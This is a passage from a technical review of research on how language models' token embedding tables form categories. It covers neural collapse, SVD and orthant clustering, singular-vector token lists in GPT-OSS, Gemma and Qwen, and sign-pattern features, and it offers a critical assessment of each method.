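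Small arithmetic tasks show the progression clearly. When a feed-forward network learned to add two numbers, the numbers' rows first formed a smooth sequence, and later the odd numbers also separated from the even ones. In a multiplication task, the rows had grouped by largest odd factor after 100 epochs (passes through the data), with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in one group and 3, 6 and 12 in another. The numbers' signatures contained the same groups. Changing only the random seed could result in a substantially different arrangement, so the structure in a finished table may be one of several the same data could have produced.

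The researchers then trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, the correlation between row similarities and next-token similarities rose from nearly zero to an early peak, then fell to a stable level above zero. They also fitted a simple formula that predicts row similarities from first-order signatures. Its error on tokens left out of the fit dropped early and stayed low for the rest of training. The next-token signature therefore seems to dominate only at the start of training.

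The evidence about meaning comes from the signatures, which are corpus statistics that group colours and countries and arrange the weekdays in a cycle. These categories therefore exist in the text before any model trains on it. However, the 200 most frequent tokens probably include few colours or weekdays, so the experiment doesn't directly show when such categories enter the trained table.

### Categories that appear and then fade

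Categories disappear from the support matrix if every context has only one next token, as most long contexts do. They would also disappear under *neural collapse*, a phenomenon observed in classifiers. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), it usually occurs when training continues after the model has stopped making errors and the loss approaches zero. The last-layer vectors of all inputs with the same label converge to one point, the points for different labels end up equally far apart, and the output rows line up with those points. In a fully collapsed language model, "dog" would therefore be as far from "cat" as from "oak".

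Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested what happens before that point. In their simplest experiment, each input consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct label for this example is "red circle". The 800 distinct inputs are divided evenly among eight labels, 100 to each, and the labels combine two colours with four shapes. The labels are unrelated tokens, so nothing in them indicates that red circles and red squares share a colour.

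The researchers trained transformers with up to eight layers and a width of up to 64. They measured how well the similarities between last-layer vectors matched two patterns: how many attributes two inputs share, and whether they have the same label. By epoch 30, the similarities closely reflected shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000, this correlation had weakened, and the labels had become more equally spaced. Both the early match and the later shift were strongest in the largest models, so the early categories didn't arise from a lack of space.

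Probability signatures may explain this. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four labels, so they have nearly the same label signature, and the gradient pushes their rows in similar directions. As a result, inputs that contain either token get similar vectors. Zhao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a model that only adds the input vectors and scales the sum to length 1, without attention or multiple layers. They proved that the first training step already moves this model towards the pattern of shared attributes, under certain assumptions about the starting values. Without the scaling, the categories remained at the end of training, so whether they fade depends on the architecture as well as the data.

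Collapse was less complete in two more elaborate artificial languages. One had 10,000 sentences in which the kinds of subject and verb determined the kind of object, and some kinds were much more common than others. The early categories weakened, but irregular similarities between labels remained. In the other language, a word's position in a nested grammatical structure determined which category mattered. Traces of the categories were still visible at epoch 10,000 and were strongest in models of width 8 and 16. The models of width 8 could not collapse fully, because there were 16 labels and 16 points can be equally far apart only in 15 or more dimensions.

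If language models followed the same course, categories would be easier to find in a copy saved early in training than in the finished model, and a category missing from the finished model might still have been learned earlier. But there are reasons to doubt that large language models get this far. The experiments repeated the same data thousands of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found that label-driven clusters took over only after training accuracy had reached 100%, which language models don't approach on ordinary text. Large language models also have far more tokens than coordinates, so their output rows cannot all be equally far apart.

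Zhao and colleagues also measured context vectors, not the rows of a token embedding matrix. In their transformers, collapse was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could retain the categories. An output embedding matrix is therefore more likely to lose categories than a separate input embedding matrix.

### Tracking the tables through pretraining

Papadimitriou and Prince provide a more direct test by following both tables through the training of real language models. They examined 153 saved copies of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. In each copy, they compared distances between words with human ratings of how similar the words are, including those in the SimLex dataset. They used only pairs in which each word has its own token. They also tested whether words with the same part of speech, or verbs of the same grammatical class, were closer together than other words. Their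 measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists rank the pairs identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation with SimLex approached its final level within 10,000 training steps. Overall, correlations with semantic and syntactic measures peaked around 15% of the way through training. After that, the syntactic correlations levelled off and the semantic ones stayed near their early values. The categories formed early in these models, as they did in the artificial languages, but here they did not fade. Input and output tables behaved similarly.

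The rows matched ratings of similarity (as between "cup" and "mug") much better than ratings of relatedness (as between "cup" and "coffee"). This result fits an explanation based on the support matrix and next-token signatures better than one based on simple co-occurrence, which would also favour related words.

Meaning and grammar settled early, while word frequency had a growing influence on distances. The rows kept changing quickly, and the input and output tables became less alike. The table can therefore keep developing after its match with human ratings has stabilized.

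Papadimitriou and Prince compared the distances within groups of words at each point in training with the distances in the finished model. Frequent words and function words approached their final arrangement sooner than rare words and content words. One possible reason is that an input row gets a gradient only from text that contains its token, an effect represented by the factor r_α in Yao and Xu's formula. Rare words also keep traces of their random starting values, so a category of rare words may look less coherent in the embedding matrix than their use in the text would suggest.

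### Training with a frozen table

Researchers can test whether a model needs categories in its input table by fixing the table before training and letting only the rest of the model learn. *Context Staircase* reports a small experiment of this kind on modular addition. A feed-forward network learned much faster when its fixed rows came from first-order signatures than when it learned the rows itself. Fixed random rows also did better than trainable ones early on. All numbers have the same label signature in this task, so the first updates made the trainable rows more alike, while the random rows stayed distinct.

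However, a model can have well-organised embedding rows and still fail to learn its task. A model with attention but no feed-forward layers developed a clear mathematical structure in its embedding table but didn't learn modular addition, apparently because the rest of the network couldn't use that structure.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, froze the input tables of small language models. He drew each token as a black-and-white image, with its letters side by side, and resized the image to 32 × 32 pixels. This gave 1,024 numbers per token, which he converted to principal components and scaled to length 1. The rows clustered mainly by token length, because squeezing more letters into the same square makes the image denser. Nothing in this method would place words for animals or professions close together unless they looked alike.

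The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens of English, some with Russian or Chinese as well. Bochkov reports that the frozen models produced coherent text. At 0.5 billion parameters, a frozen model's training loss followed nearly the same curve as that of an otherwise identical model with a trainable table. The later layers must therefore have learned the distinctions of meaning needed to predict text this well, using the table only to identify tokens.

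Bochkov goes further and argues that trainable tables interfere with learning, because one vector has to represent both a token's form and its meaning. His main evidence is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, on which the frozen model scored 22.29% and the trainable one 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so neither is evidence of reasoning, and the gap may reflect how often the models produced a valid answer. The frozen models' advantage also wasn't consistent across vocabularies. Two that used the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo, another language model, scored 7.0% and 4.4% on high-school physics, below all three trainable models, which scored 12.4% to 14.2%.

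The similar loss curves are better evidence, but they don't show that a table without useful structure works equally well. "Walked" and "jumped" end in the same letters, so their images partly indicate grammatical category. As a control, Bochkov trained a 0.2-billion-parameter model with random pixels in place of the letters. It also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. An ordinary trainable table starts from random values too, so adjusting the rows seems to speed up learning a lot.

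A small model can therefore learn to predict text without categories in its input table, although they may make learning faster. Bochkov didn't test models above 0.5 billion parameters. He also froze only the input table, so the output table could still acquire categories, and the experiment cannot show whether a model needs those.

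## Singular vectors and their sign combinations in trained models

The theory of next-token prediction predicts the singular directions of an output table but not its raw coordinates. So a natural way to look for categories in a trained table is to compute its SVD and see which tokens have large values on the leading directions. A researcher can interpret the directions one at a time or combine several.

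### Orthant clustering

Zhao and Thrampoulidis combine directions by their signs, in four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the table, W = PΣQᵀ, and take the tokens' positions from P.
2. Choose p directions, normally the p with the largest singular values.
3. List each token's p signs, and put tokens with the same list into one group.
4. Rank the tokens in each group by *typicality*, the sum of the absolute values of their p positions.

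In the earlier example with "dog", "cat", "rose" and "oak", one direction gives two groups, the animals and the plants. "Dog" is the more typical animal, with 0.60 against 0.37 for "cat". With two directions, each word is in its own group. A larger p gives finer categories but splits the broad ones.

Each added direction splits the existing groups and never merges any, so the groups are nested in any table, even one of random numbers. To find out whether the nesting follows a hierarchy of meaning, we have to look at which words are grouped together.

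Keeping only the signs also discards how close a token is to the boundary. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call a word neutral on a direction if its value there is small, but its sign is still used. If all members of a category are neutral on one of the chosen directions, noise splits the category roughly in half, and three such directions split it into eight parts. Ranking by typicality helps only partly, because a token at (0.90, 0.01) has a typicality of 0.91 and outranks one at (0.40, 0.40), with 0.80, although the first token's second sign is nearly random. Ranking by the smallest absolute value would reverse the order.

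### Two small collections of text

Zhao and Thrampoulidis first tried the method on text statistics, without a trained model. They took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and did the same with WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then built the centred support matrix for each dataset and computed its SVD. The results therefore describe the categories available in the text. Whether a trained embedding table contains the same categories depends on whether the theory is right.

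Single directions were mostly uninterpretable. In the four examples Zhao and Thrampoulidis give, two from each collection, the 40 words with the largest values at one end of the direction don't form a recognisable category. Combining the signs of the first five to seven directions worked much better. In TinyStories, this produced groups of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In WikiText, it produced groups of months, numbers and units, and a group of prepositions and conjunctions.

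In TinyStories, words with a positive sign on the first two directions are verbs. Among these, a positive sign on the third direction marks the past tense and a negative sign marks the present. The fifth direction then separates present-tense verbs from "-ing" forms.

Nava and Wyart's tree of organisms suggests why a combination can be interpretable when its parts aren't. One direction separates plants from animals. Another has "flower" and "bird" at one end and "tree" and "fish" at the other, which looks meaningless by itself, but it separates flowers from trees among the plants and birds from fish among the animals. The third direction in TinyStories may work similarly, with its sign marking tense among verbs and something else among other words.

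The same procedure groups contexts. In TinyStories, contexts ending in "want to", "love to" or "have to" have the same signs as a group of infinitives, and contexts with "was so" or "was very" have the same signs as a group of descriptive adjectives. SVD itself makes such matches likely, because it computes a word's position on a direction as a weighted sum over contexts, and the contexts that the word follows shift it towards their own end of the direction. The matches are a useful check on the interpretation of the groups but not independent evidence for them.

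Most of the categories are grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and short contexts.

### The k-means variant

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also ran k-means on the words' positions along the same directions. This method, spectral clustering, usually uses k directions to find k clusters. They used only log₂(k), because the signs along p directions define 2^p orthants. With 5 directions and 32 clusters, they again found past-tense verbs and proper names in TinyStories. With 6 directions and 64 clusters, they found numbers and conjunctions in WikiText.

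Orthants depend on the choice of axes, unlike k-means clusters. But k-means puts every word in one of k clusters, even if the word doesn't belong with the others, whereas orthants may be empty. Both methods found past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers, which suggests that these groups don't depend on the exact choice of axes. This agreement is the best support for the categories in these experiments, though it comes from only a few clusters that Zhao and Thrampoulidis selected for display.

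### The table of GPT-2

For a trained model, they computed the SVD of the token embedding matrix that GPT-2 uses for both input and output. They then grouped tokens by the signs of their components along the first four, five and six singular directions. They report interpretable groups here too, and see them as evidence that richer training text produces richer categories.

The evidence consists of word clouds of each group's 40 most typical tokens, sized by typicality. These are reasonably informative for the small collections, because with 1,000 words and five directions an average group has 31 members, and the cloud can show all of them. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. With six directions, an average group has 785 members and the cloud shows about 5% of them. With four directions, it shows little more than 1%. The tokens shown are also the farthest from zero, where a group is likely to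 look most coherent.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis don't score the groups or compare them with a baseline. For the small collections, they chose the p that gave the most interpretable groups. They expect only some of the 2^p groups to be coherent, and they consider this an advantage because not every combination of signs should correspond to a category in language. But a reader who looks through 64 groups for familiar categories will remember the good ones, and without a score there is no way to correct for this.

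A simple score would count the pairs of months that a method puts in the same group. A perfect method would put all 66 pairs together, whereas distributing the months at random over 64 equally large groups would put about one pair together. A second test could rotate the p directions at random within the space they span and count again. If the count stayed the same, the singular directions would matter only for selecting that p-dimensional space.

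Centring may also affect the number of groups. In the centred support matrix, every direction is guaranteed to have words on both sides of zero. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe no centring step for GPT-2's table, and without one this guarantee doesn't hold. If GPT-2's first direction follows the average row, nearly all tokens have the same sign on it, so four directions give about eight well-filled groups instead of sixteen.

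### Single vectors in larger models

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied SVD to the output tables of three more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. These models are much larger than GPT-2 in vocabulary and width, but Miyashita read the directions one at a time without combining their signs. The results therefore don't show whether orthant clustering works at this scale.

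The code takes five lines. It computes the SVD of the table as stored and lists the 20 tokens with the highest values on each of the first 30 columns of P, which Miyashita calls left singular vectors. To measure how coherent a list is, Miyashita defines the *vocabulary cluster score*, the average cosine similarity between the rows of all pairs of tokens in the list:

| Model | Table | Average score | Highest score | Largest singular value ÷ second |
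|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 3.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 5.92 |

The highest scores are approximate because some of Miyashita's numbers are inconsistent. GPT-OSS's first vector scores 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, and one of Qwen's vectors scores 0.66, above the stated maximum.

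The next table gives some of the lists, ordered by score. Miyashita numbers the vectors from 0.

| Model and vector | Tokens at the top | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | "itſelf", "houſe", "Monſieur" | 0.90 |
| Gemma 6 | Closing brackets with semicolons and line ends | 0.75 |
| Qwen 7 | Korean characters | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | French plural adjectives, such as "sauvages" and "actuels" | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 9 | An underscore followed by one or two letters | 0.34 |
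| Gemma 14 | "obviously", "inevitably", "needlessly" | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 7 | "INTERNAL", "VALID", "REQUIRED" | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS 15 | "pizzas", "cups", "laptops" | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS 19 | "ecommerce", "advertiser", "Etsy" | 0.12 |

The first group consists of English and French words printed with the long s (ſ), which went out of use around 1800. The top scores in the table belong to groups defined by spelling, punctuation or script. The groups that seem most based on meaning, such as the one about online business, have some of the lowest scores. Miyashita acknowledges that the score can't distinguish these kinds of similarity and inspected the lists by hand.

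Some of Miyashita's interpretations are more semantic than the token lists support. Miyashita interprets "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED" as vocabulary from formal specifications, but the same list contains "SOME" and "SINGLE", and the feature all its tokens share is that they are in capitals. Miyashita describes another GPT-OSS vector, with "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" near the top, as a direction for attributes and categories. The fragments "Frequ", "Perman" and "Stabil" are also near the top, so a better description may be "capitalised words and beginnings of words", as in headings. In both cases, the right comparison group would be other capitalised tokens.

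The adverbs on Gemma's vector 14 are a better candidate for a category of meaning. They express a speaker's attitude or judgement, and they include the French "malheureusement" ("unfortunately"), which lacks the English ending "-ly".

Miyashita's lists may seem to conflict with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that single directions are uninterpretable. *The implicit geometry of language*, Zhao's 2025 thesis on the same theory, also describes the singular vectors as aligned with interpretable semantic directions. Part of the difference is that Miyashita counts punctuation and scripts as interpretable. Sample size also matters. Twenty tokens are one in 10,000 of GPT-OSS's vocabulary, while 40 words at one end of a direction in TinyStories are about 8% of the words on that side. The extreme end of a direction can be coherent even if the direction as a whole doesn't separate a category from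 other tokens. An AUC for adverbs, for example, would show the difference because it depends on the rank of every adverb, not only the 20 ranked highest.

### One group on several vectors

Words spelled with a long s (ſ) rank highest on three of Gemma's first six singular vectors (0, 4 and 5). Six tokens, including "itſelf", "myſelf" and "Monſieur", rank in the top 15 on all three. In Qwen, Korean characters dominate vectors 3, 7, 12 and 13.

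Two perpendicular columns of P can have the same tokens at the top. The products of their entries must add up to zero over the whole vocabulary, but a few large positive products can be offset by many small negative ones. SVD doesn't give each category its own axis. The long-s words lie diagonally between vectors 0, 4 and 5, and a combination of signs on these vectors might pick them out more cleanly than any one vector does.

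Such obscure tokens appear in the leading singular vectors because SVD counts each row once, however often its token occurs in text. A vocabulary with thousands of Korean tokens can therefore have a Korean direction with a large singular value even if Korean makes up little of the training text. The leading vectors reflect both what the tokenizer's designers put into the vocabulary and what the model learned from the text.

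Miyashita infers from the long-s words that Gemma trained on a large amount of old printed text. These words might instead stand out because they were rare in the training text. At every position in the text, training lowers the scores of tokens that don't come next. A very rare token receives hardly any other signal on the output side, so the rows of rare tokens tend to move in similar directions and could form a tight group. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often the tokens occurred in Gemma's training text.

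### What centring would change

Miyashita's code doesn't subtract the average row before the SVD, and this may have a large effect. Gemma's first singular value is 409.66 and its second is 107.16, and the square of the first is about three times the sum of the squares of the next nineteen. An average row far from zero would produce this kind of gap.

Miyashita interprets the singular values as different strategies for selecting words. On this reading, Gemma's few dominant directions make its output easier to control, Qwen has one dominant direction and many nearly equal ones, and GPT-OSS's vocabulary is spread over a more gradual hierarchy. Miyashita suggests that Google may have trained Gemma to have this structure, but stresses that there is no evidence for this.

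The average row of an output table doesn't affect a model's predictions, except slightly in Gemma 2, which limits large scores before softmax. If the first singular vector mostly follows the average row, the large ratios in Gemma and Qwen are weak evidence of how the models choose words. Subtracting the average row and repeating the SVD would settle whether this is the case and take very little compute.

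The top tokens of the first vector in GPT-OSS are the comma, the opening bracket, "in", "and", "the" and "a". Miyashita concludes that the direction encodes syntactic structure, but it could also reflect frequency, since these tokens are among the most common in English text.

The singular directions of the stored output table aren't uniquely fundamental axes of word choice. All three models scale the final vector to a standard length before applying the table. Miyashita argues that only the vector's direction then matters, which would make the singular directions fundamental. But the models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight after this scaling. We can include the weights in the table by multiplying each column by its weight. The model's predictions stay the same, but the SVD of the new table generally gives different directions.

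### Both ends of a vector

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of column k in both P and Q doesn't change their product, so different software may return different signs for the same table. This doesn't affect orthant clustering, because a reversal changes a group's label but not its members. It does matter if we read only the highest values. In the four-word example, the animals are at the positive end of the first direction and the plants are at the negative end. Someone who looked only at the positive end would find the animals and miss the plants, or the reverse if the software returned the opposite sign.

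Miyashita lists the tokens at one end of each of thirty vectors. The tokens at the other end, which score highest when the final vector points the opposite way, may be just as coherent.

The choice of sign also complicates Miyashita's comparison of base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI has released GPT-OSS-120B only as an instruct model. In Gemma, the token lists were the same before and after the further training, and the cluster scores differed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, several vectors changed. For example, the top tokens of vector 1 were brackets in the base model, with a score of 0.33, but words from several languages in the instruct model, with a score of 0.23.

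Miyashita concludes that the further training reassigned these directions from symbols to words. A reversal of sign could produce the same change if the vector had brackets at one end and the words at the other in both models. Two vectors with similar singular values could also have mixed or swapped places, which is a real risk in Qwen, whose second to twentieth singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31. Miyashita cites research in which reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's parameters, and argues that such small changes are unlikely to rotate the leading directions much. That argument fits the results for Gemma, but it also makes a large reorganisation of Qwen's vectors less plausible. Comparing the vectors directly, ignoring their signs, would distinguish these possibilities.

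Several Qwen vectors with cluster scores below 0.20 also contained vocabulary that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish. Because it appeared in both versions of Qwen, Miyashita argues that it came from the original training and that later safety training doesn't remove it. Without the lists, other researchers can't tell whether these tokens form a category or are a few offensive words among unrelated ones. They also can't infer from the tokens' place at the end of a vector how often the model would produce them.

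### Tokens with weak rows

Miyashita uses the same SVD to look for tokens that the model has barely learned. The *weighted projection score* multiplies the absolute value of a token's position on each of the d directions by that direction's singular value, then adds up the results. It resembles typicality, but it includes every direction and gives more weight to those with larger singular values. In effect, it measures the size of the token's row.

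Miyashita flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS, 5,543 in Gemma and 5,885 in Qwen that scored more than two standard deviations below the average. The lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS were reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary, which stand for no text. Chinese gambling and lottery spam scored slightly higher, as did a known "glitch token", which makes a model behave erratically. In Qwen, many Thai, Arabic and Hebrew tokens and some reserved entries had almost exactly the same minimum score.

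These tokens can create false categories, so it makes sense to check them before looking for categories. If training left their rows nearly identical, k-means would group them into a very tight cluster with an average cosine similarity close to 1. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, though. In Gemma, the lowest scores went mainly to single ASCII characters and control characters, which Miyashita suspects are redundant entries rather than true glitch tokens.

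### What the cluster score measures

The cluster score partly reflects how the tokens were selected, because tokens with high values on the same vector have, by definition, a large part of their rows in common. If each of 20 rows has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with some direction and the rows are otherwise unrelated, the average similarity between two rows is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the average score in Qwen.

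The top 20 tokens on a leading vector would score below 0.01 in a table of random numbers as large as GPT-OSS's, so the much higher observed scores reflect structure in the tables. However, a score of 0.25 may mean only that the tokens share one direction, not that they form a compact group.

Not centring the embeddings raises the scores further. Miyashita's singular values and average weighted projection scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the tokens' positions on each direction are roughly normally distributed, the first direction accounts for up to about 22% of the sum of squared entries in Gemma, 12% in Qwen and 4% in GPT-OSS. If that direction also follows the average row, two random tokens would have average cosine similarities of about 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04. The average cluster scores of 0.39, 0.25 and 0.14 put the models in the same order. Much of the difference between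 the models' scores may therefore be unrelated to how well they organise their vocabularies.

The average row can't explain a score of 0.90, so the long-s words in Gemma probably form a tight group. For the lower scores, a fairer test would centre the table, remove the direction used for the selection from every row, and compare the top tokens with random tokens of similar frequency and spelling. Any remaining similarity would be evidence that the tokens have more in common than a high value on one vector.

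## Sign patterns in the raw coordinates

The theory of next-token prediction doesn't determine the raw coordinates of an embedding table. If nothing else determined them, a token's sign on coordinate 512 would be no more informative than its sign along a random direction. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, June 2026) argues that the raw signs are informative. In this view, each coordinate acts as a two-way switch, and a category is a set of coordinates on which most of its members have the same sign.

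Nalagatla has since revised the paper and retitled it *The Signs Were Always There*. In the first version, Nalagatla looked for categories only in vectors that a model computes as it runs, mainly hidden states (the outputs of its layers). The latest version also covers the embedding matrix, and many of the numbers have changed.

### Counting matching signs

The method needs a list of example tokens, or anchors, but no training:

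1. Replace every number in the table with its sign.
2. List 50 anchors for the category.
3. For each coordinate, find the share p of anchors with a plus sign and the share q of the whole vocabulary with a plus sign. The coordinate's score is (1 + |p − q|)/2.
4. Keep the coordinates that score 0.75 or above. For each, record the sign that is more common among the anchors than in the vocabulary.
5. Score any token by the fraction of kept coordinates on which it has the recorded sign.

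The score in step 3 is the AUC of a single sign, with ties counted as half. Nalagatla calls the kept coordinates and their recorded signs a *feature*. The feature has its own AUC, based on the token scores from step 5.

Suppose a table has five coordinates and the anchors are 50 animals:

| Coordinate | Animals with + | All tokens with + | Score | Recorded sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 40% | 0.78 | + |
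| 2 | 10% | 64% | 0.77 | − |
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 0.52 | not kept |
| 4 | 90% | 30% | 0.80 | + |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | not kept |

Coordinate 3 is positive for nearly all animals, but it is dropped because it is also positive for nearly everything else. If "otter" has the signs (+, −, +, +, −), it matches on all three kept coordinates and scores 1. If "teapot" has (+, +, +, −, +), it matches only on coordinate 1 and scores 0.33.

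The 0.75 threshold is strict. If half the vocabulary is positive on a coordinate, the score reaches 0.75 only when every anchor has the same sign. The score can be much higher only when most of the vocabulary has one sign and the anchors have the other.

Orthant clustering puts two tokens in different groups if their signs differ on any one of the chosen coordinates. If we count sign matches instead, a category member that is near zero on a few coordinates can still score well.

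### Labelled categories

Nalagatla drew up 175 categories, including animals, emotions, currencies, conjunctions and physics terms, and tested them in Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B (171 categories only) and Qwen3-32B. In the embedding matrices, the features had AUCs of 0.995 to 1.000. Some of these models use the same table for input and output and others use separate ones, so the result doesn't depend on sharing.

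For hidden states, *The Signs Were Always There* feeds each token to the model alone, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and reads the signs three-quarters of the way through the layers. The results are better than in the first version:

| Hidden states in the four models | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the whole feature | 0.975–0.993 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Average AUC of a category's best coordinate | 0.772–0.844 | 0.854–0.877 |
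| Gemma categories with a coordinate at 0.75 or above | 137 of 175 | 175 of 175 |

At least part of the improvement comes from adding the opening marker. The first version left it out, although the models were always trained with it. Removing it again brought Gemma back down to 137 categories.

After the first layer or two, a category's best coordinate already separated it with an average AUC of 0.854 to 0.880, about the same as in much deeper layers. But in the first version, Nalagatla found that the sets of coordinates for a category in different layers overlapped by only about 4%. We therefore can't use hidden states to find which coordinates of the embedding matrix identify animals.

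Hidden states can also reflect context, while a token's embedding row is the same in every sentence. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the hidden state for "train" matched 93% of the vehicle feature's signs in a sentence about the vehicle but only 45% in one about training a network.

The general procedure, as described, doesn't hold back any anchors for testing. With 50 anchors this hardly matters, because 50 unrelated tokens almost never all have the same sign on a balanced coordinate. But many of the listed words are not single tokens, which leaves fewer usable anchors. In a separate test on Gemma's hidden states, only 153 of the 175 categories had at least ten usable anchors, and the median was 11.

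That test built each feature from 80% of the anchors and used it to score the rest. Random sets with about nine anchors to build from produced around five coordinates by chance. All nine anchors would agree on most or all of these five, while another token would match all five about once in 32 tries. A meaningless set could therefore reach an AUC of about 0.98 if scored on the same anchors used to build its feature. The real categories had a median of 41 coordinates and an average AUC of 0.990 on held-out anchors, so chance doesn't explain them.

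Nalagatla compared this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. The autoencoder's best single feature for each category had an average AUC of 0.971 on the same tokens.

### Predictions from signs alone

If signs carry most of the information, a model should make similar predictions without the magnitudes. *The Signs Were Always There* tests this by replacing every value in the final hidden state with +1 or −1, according to its sign, before multiplying by the output table. Across 200 prompts, the original top prediction stayed first in 36.5% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, and in the top five in 55.5% to 93.5%. When the signs were randomly permuted, both rates fell to 0%.

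Keeping only the signs of the 800 largest values made the first choice more accurate in all four models. In Qwen 3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%. The signs of small values therefore seem to be mostly noise, at least for this purpose, and weighting every coordinate equally is not ideal.

The first version includes a similar test on embedding rows. Nalagatla took the majority sign of the prompt's tokens on each coordinate and ranked the vocabulary by agreement with the resulting pattern. In three models with vocabularies of up to 262,000 tokens, the correct next token was among the top 4,096 in 80.5% to 90% of cases. A fixed list of the 4,096 most frequent tokens might do nearly as well, since frequent tokens make up most of any text.

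### Finding groups without labels

Anchor lists can only find categories that somebody has already thought of. To search without such lists, *The Signs Were Always There* takes each token in the vocabulary as a seed and finds the 60 tokens whose signs match the seed's in the most coordinates.

Here the method centres the values before taking signs, so a coordinate that is positive for most of the vocabulary doesn't make unrelated tokens look alike. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, independently supports this kind of correction. It notes that a few coordinates of hidden states have unusually large averages and variances, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation to stop those few from dominating. Taking signs already removes differences in variance, but not differences in the average.

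The neighbours of an ambiguous token may belong to several categories, so the next step splits them. Suppose the seed is "orange", with 30 fruits and 30 colours as neighbours. The coordinates on which at least 80% of the neighbours have the seed's sign form a shared core, perhaps reflecting that all the tokens are English words. On other coordinates, 60% or fewer have the seed's sign, such as when 29 fruits and 4 colours share it (55%). The method clusters the neighbours using only these divisive coordinates, which should separate the fruits from the colours. It allows up to ten clusters, chooses the number that gives the shortest overall description of the data, and discards clusters with fewer than eight tokens.

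The acceptance test measures how much easier a token's signs are to predict when we know that the token belongs to a given cluster. Recording a sign that is equally likely to be plus or minus takes one bit, but if 90% of the cluster's tokens share the same sign, it takes only 0.47 bits on average. The test adds up the bits saved over all coordinates and subtracts what a random group of the same size and shape would save by chance. The cluster passes if at least one bit per member remains.

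A saving of one bit per member is easy to reach by chance when each token has thousands of signs. In a table of random signs with 248,000 rows and 2,560 columns, a token's 60 nearest neighbours would agree with it on about 54% of coordinates instead of 50%, simply because they are the closest of so many. This agreement alone saves about ten bits per member. The test is therefore strict only if its random groups also consist of nearest neighbours.

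Nalagatla's other check is more convincing. It builds a feature from half of a group's members and measures how well that feature distinguishes the other half from random tokens. The AUCs ranged from 0.985 to 1.000 in the embedding matrices and hidden states of all four models. Groups from a random table would score little above 0.5.

The search found between 37,327 and 480,798 groups per embedding matrix, with a median of 18 to 41 coordinates per group. In hidden states it found up to about 682,000 groups, with medians from 15 to 106. The first version started from 1,500 random seeds per model and turned each into one group, with an average of 609 to 2,826 coordinates. The procedures differ, so the drop in coordinates doesn't mean that categories are more compact.

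The number of groups also depends on the threshold for merging them. The method merges two groups only if the tokens they share make up at least 90% of the distinct tokens in the two combined. Two groups of ten that share nine tokens have an overlap of 9/11, or 82%, and remain separate. The average overlap between groups is at most 0.1%, but because most pairs are unrelated, the average could be this low even if there were many near-copies. Nalagatla acknowledges that the threshold determines the count, and merged Gemma's groups down to 16,000 for another experiment.

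In that experiment, a classifier used the groups from Gemma's table to sort documents by topic, language or the profession of the person described. It applied the groups to hidden states near layer 26. With the single best group for each class, its average accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 89.1% for a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer. With 50 groups, the two were nearly equal, at 94.6% and 94.4%. The groups therefore contain information useful in real text, although recognising a language may depend on spelling as much as meaning.

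None of this shows how many of the groups are semantic categories. A method that groups tokens by shared signs will also find groups based on script, spelling or frequency, though this one removes groups that consist mostly of reserved or untrained tokens. When Nalagatla inspected a sample from the first version by hand, the top tokens typically resembled each other in meaning or sound.

### One coordinate or hundreds

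A category's best single coordinate is much less accurate than its whole feature, so the results don't support a strictly local code. They also don't give a definite number of coordinates per feature, because that depends on the threshold. In the held-out test, with a threshold of 0.75, the features had a median of 41 coordinates. In another test, with a threshold of 0.70, the features had between 306 and 493.

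Nalagatla also tested whether a trained classifier could do better than counting signs. In the first version, logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate, had an average AUC of 0.9997, compared with 0.9814 for sign counting. Nalagatla concludes that training "buys almost nothing", but the difference in ranking is large. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.9814 means that about 4,600 other tokens rank above an average member of the category, and 0.9997 means about 75.

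In the latest version, a two-layer network that can combine coordinates in complex ways beats sign counting by only 0.0006 to 0.0053. This is better evidence that simple counting is enough, although sign counting now scores so close to perfect that it leaves little room for improvement.

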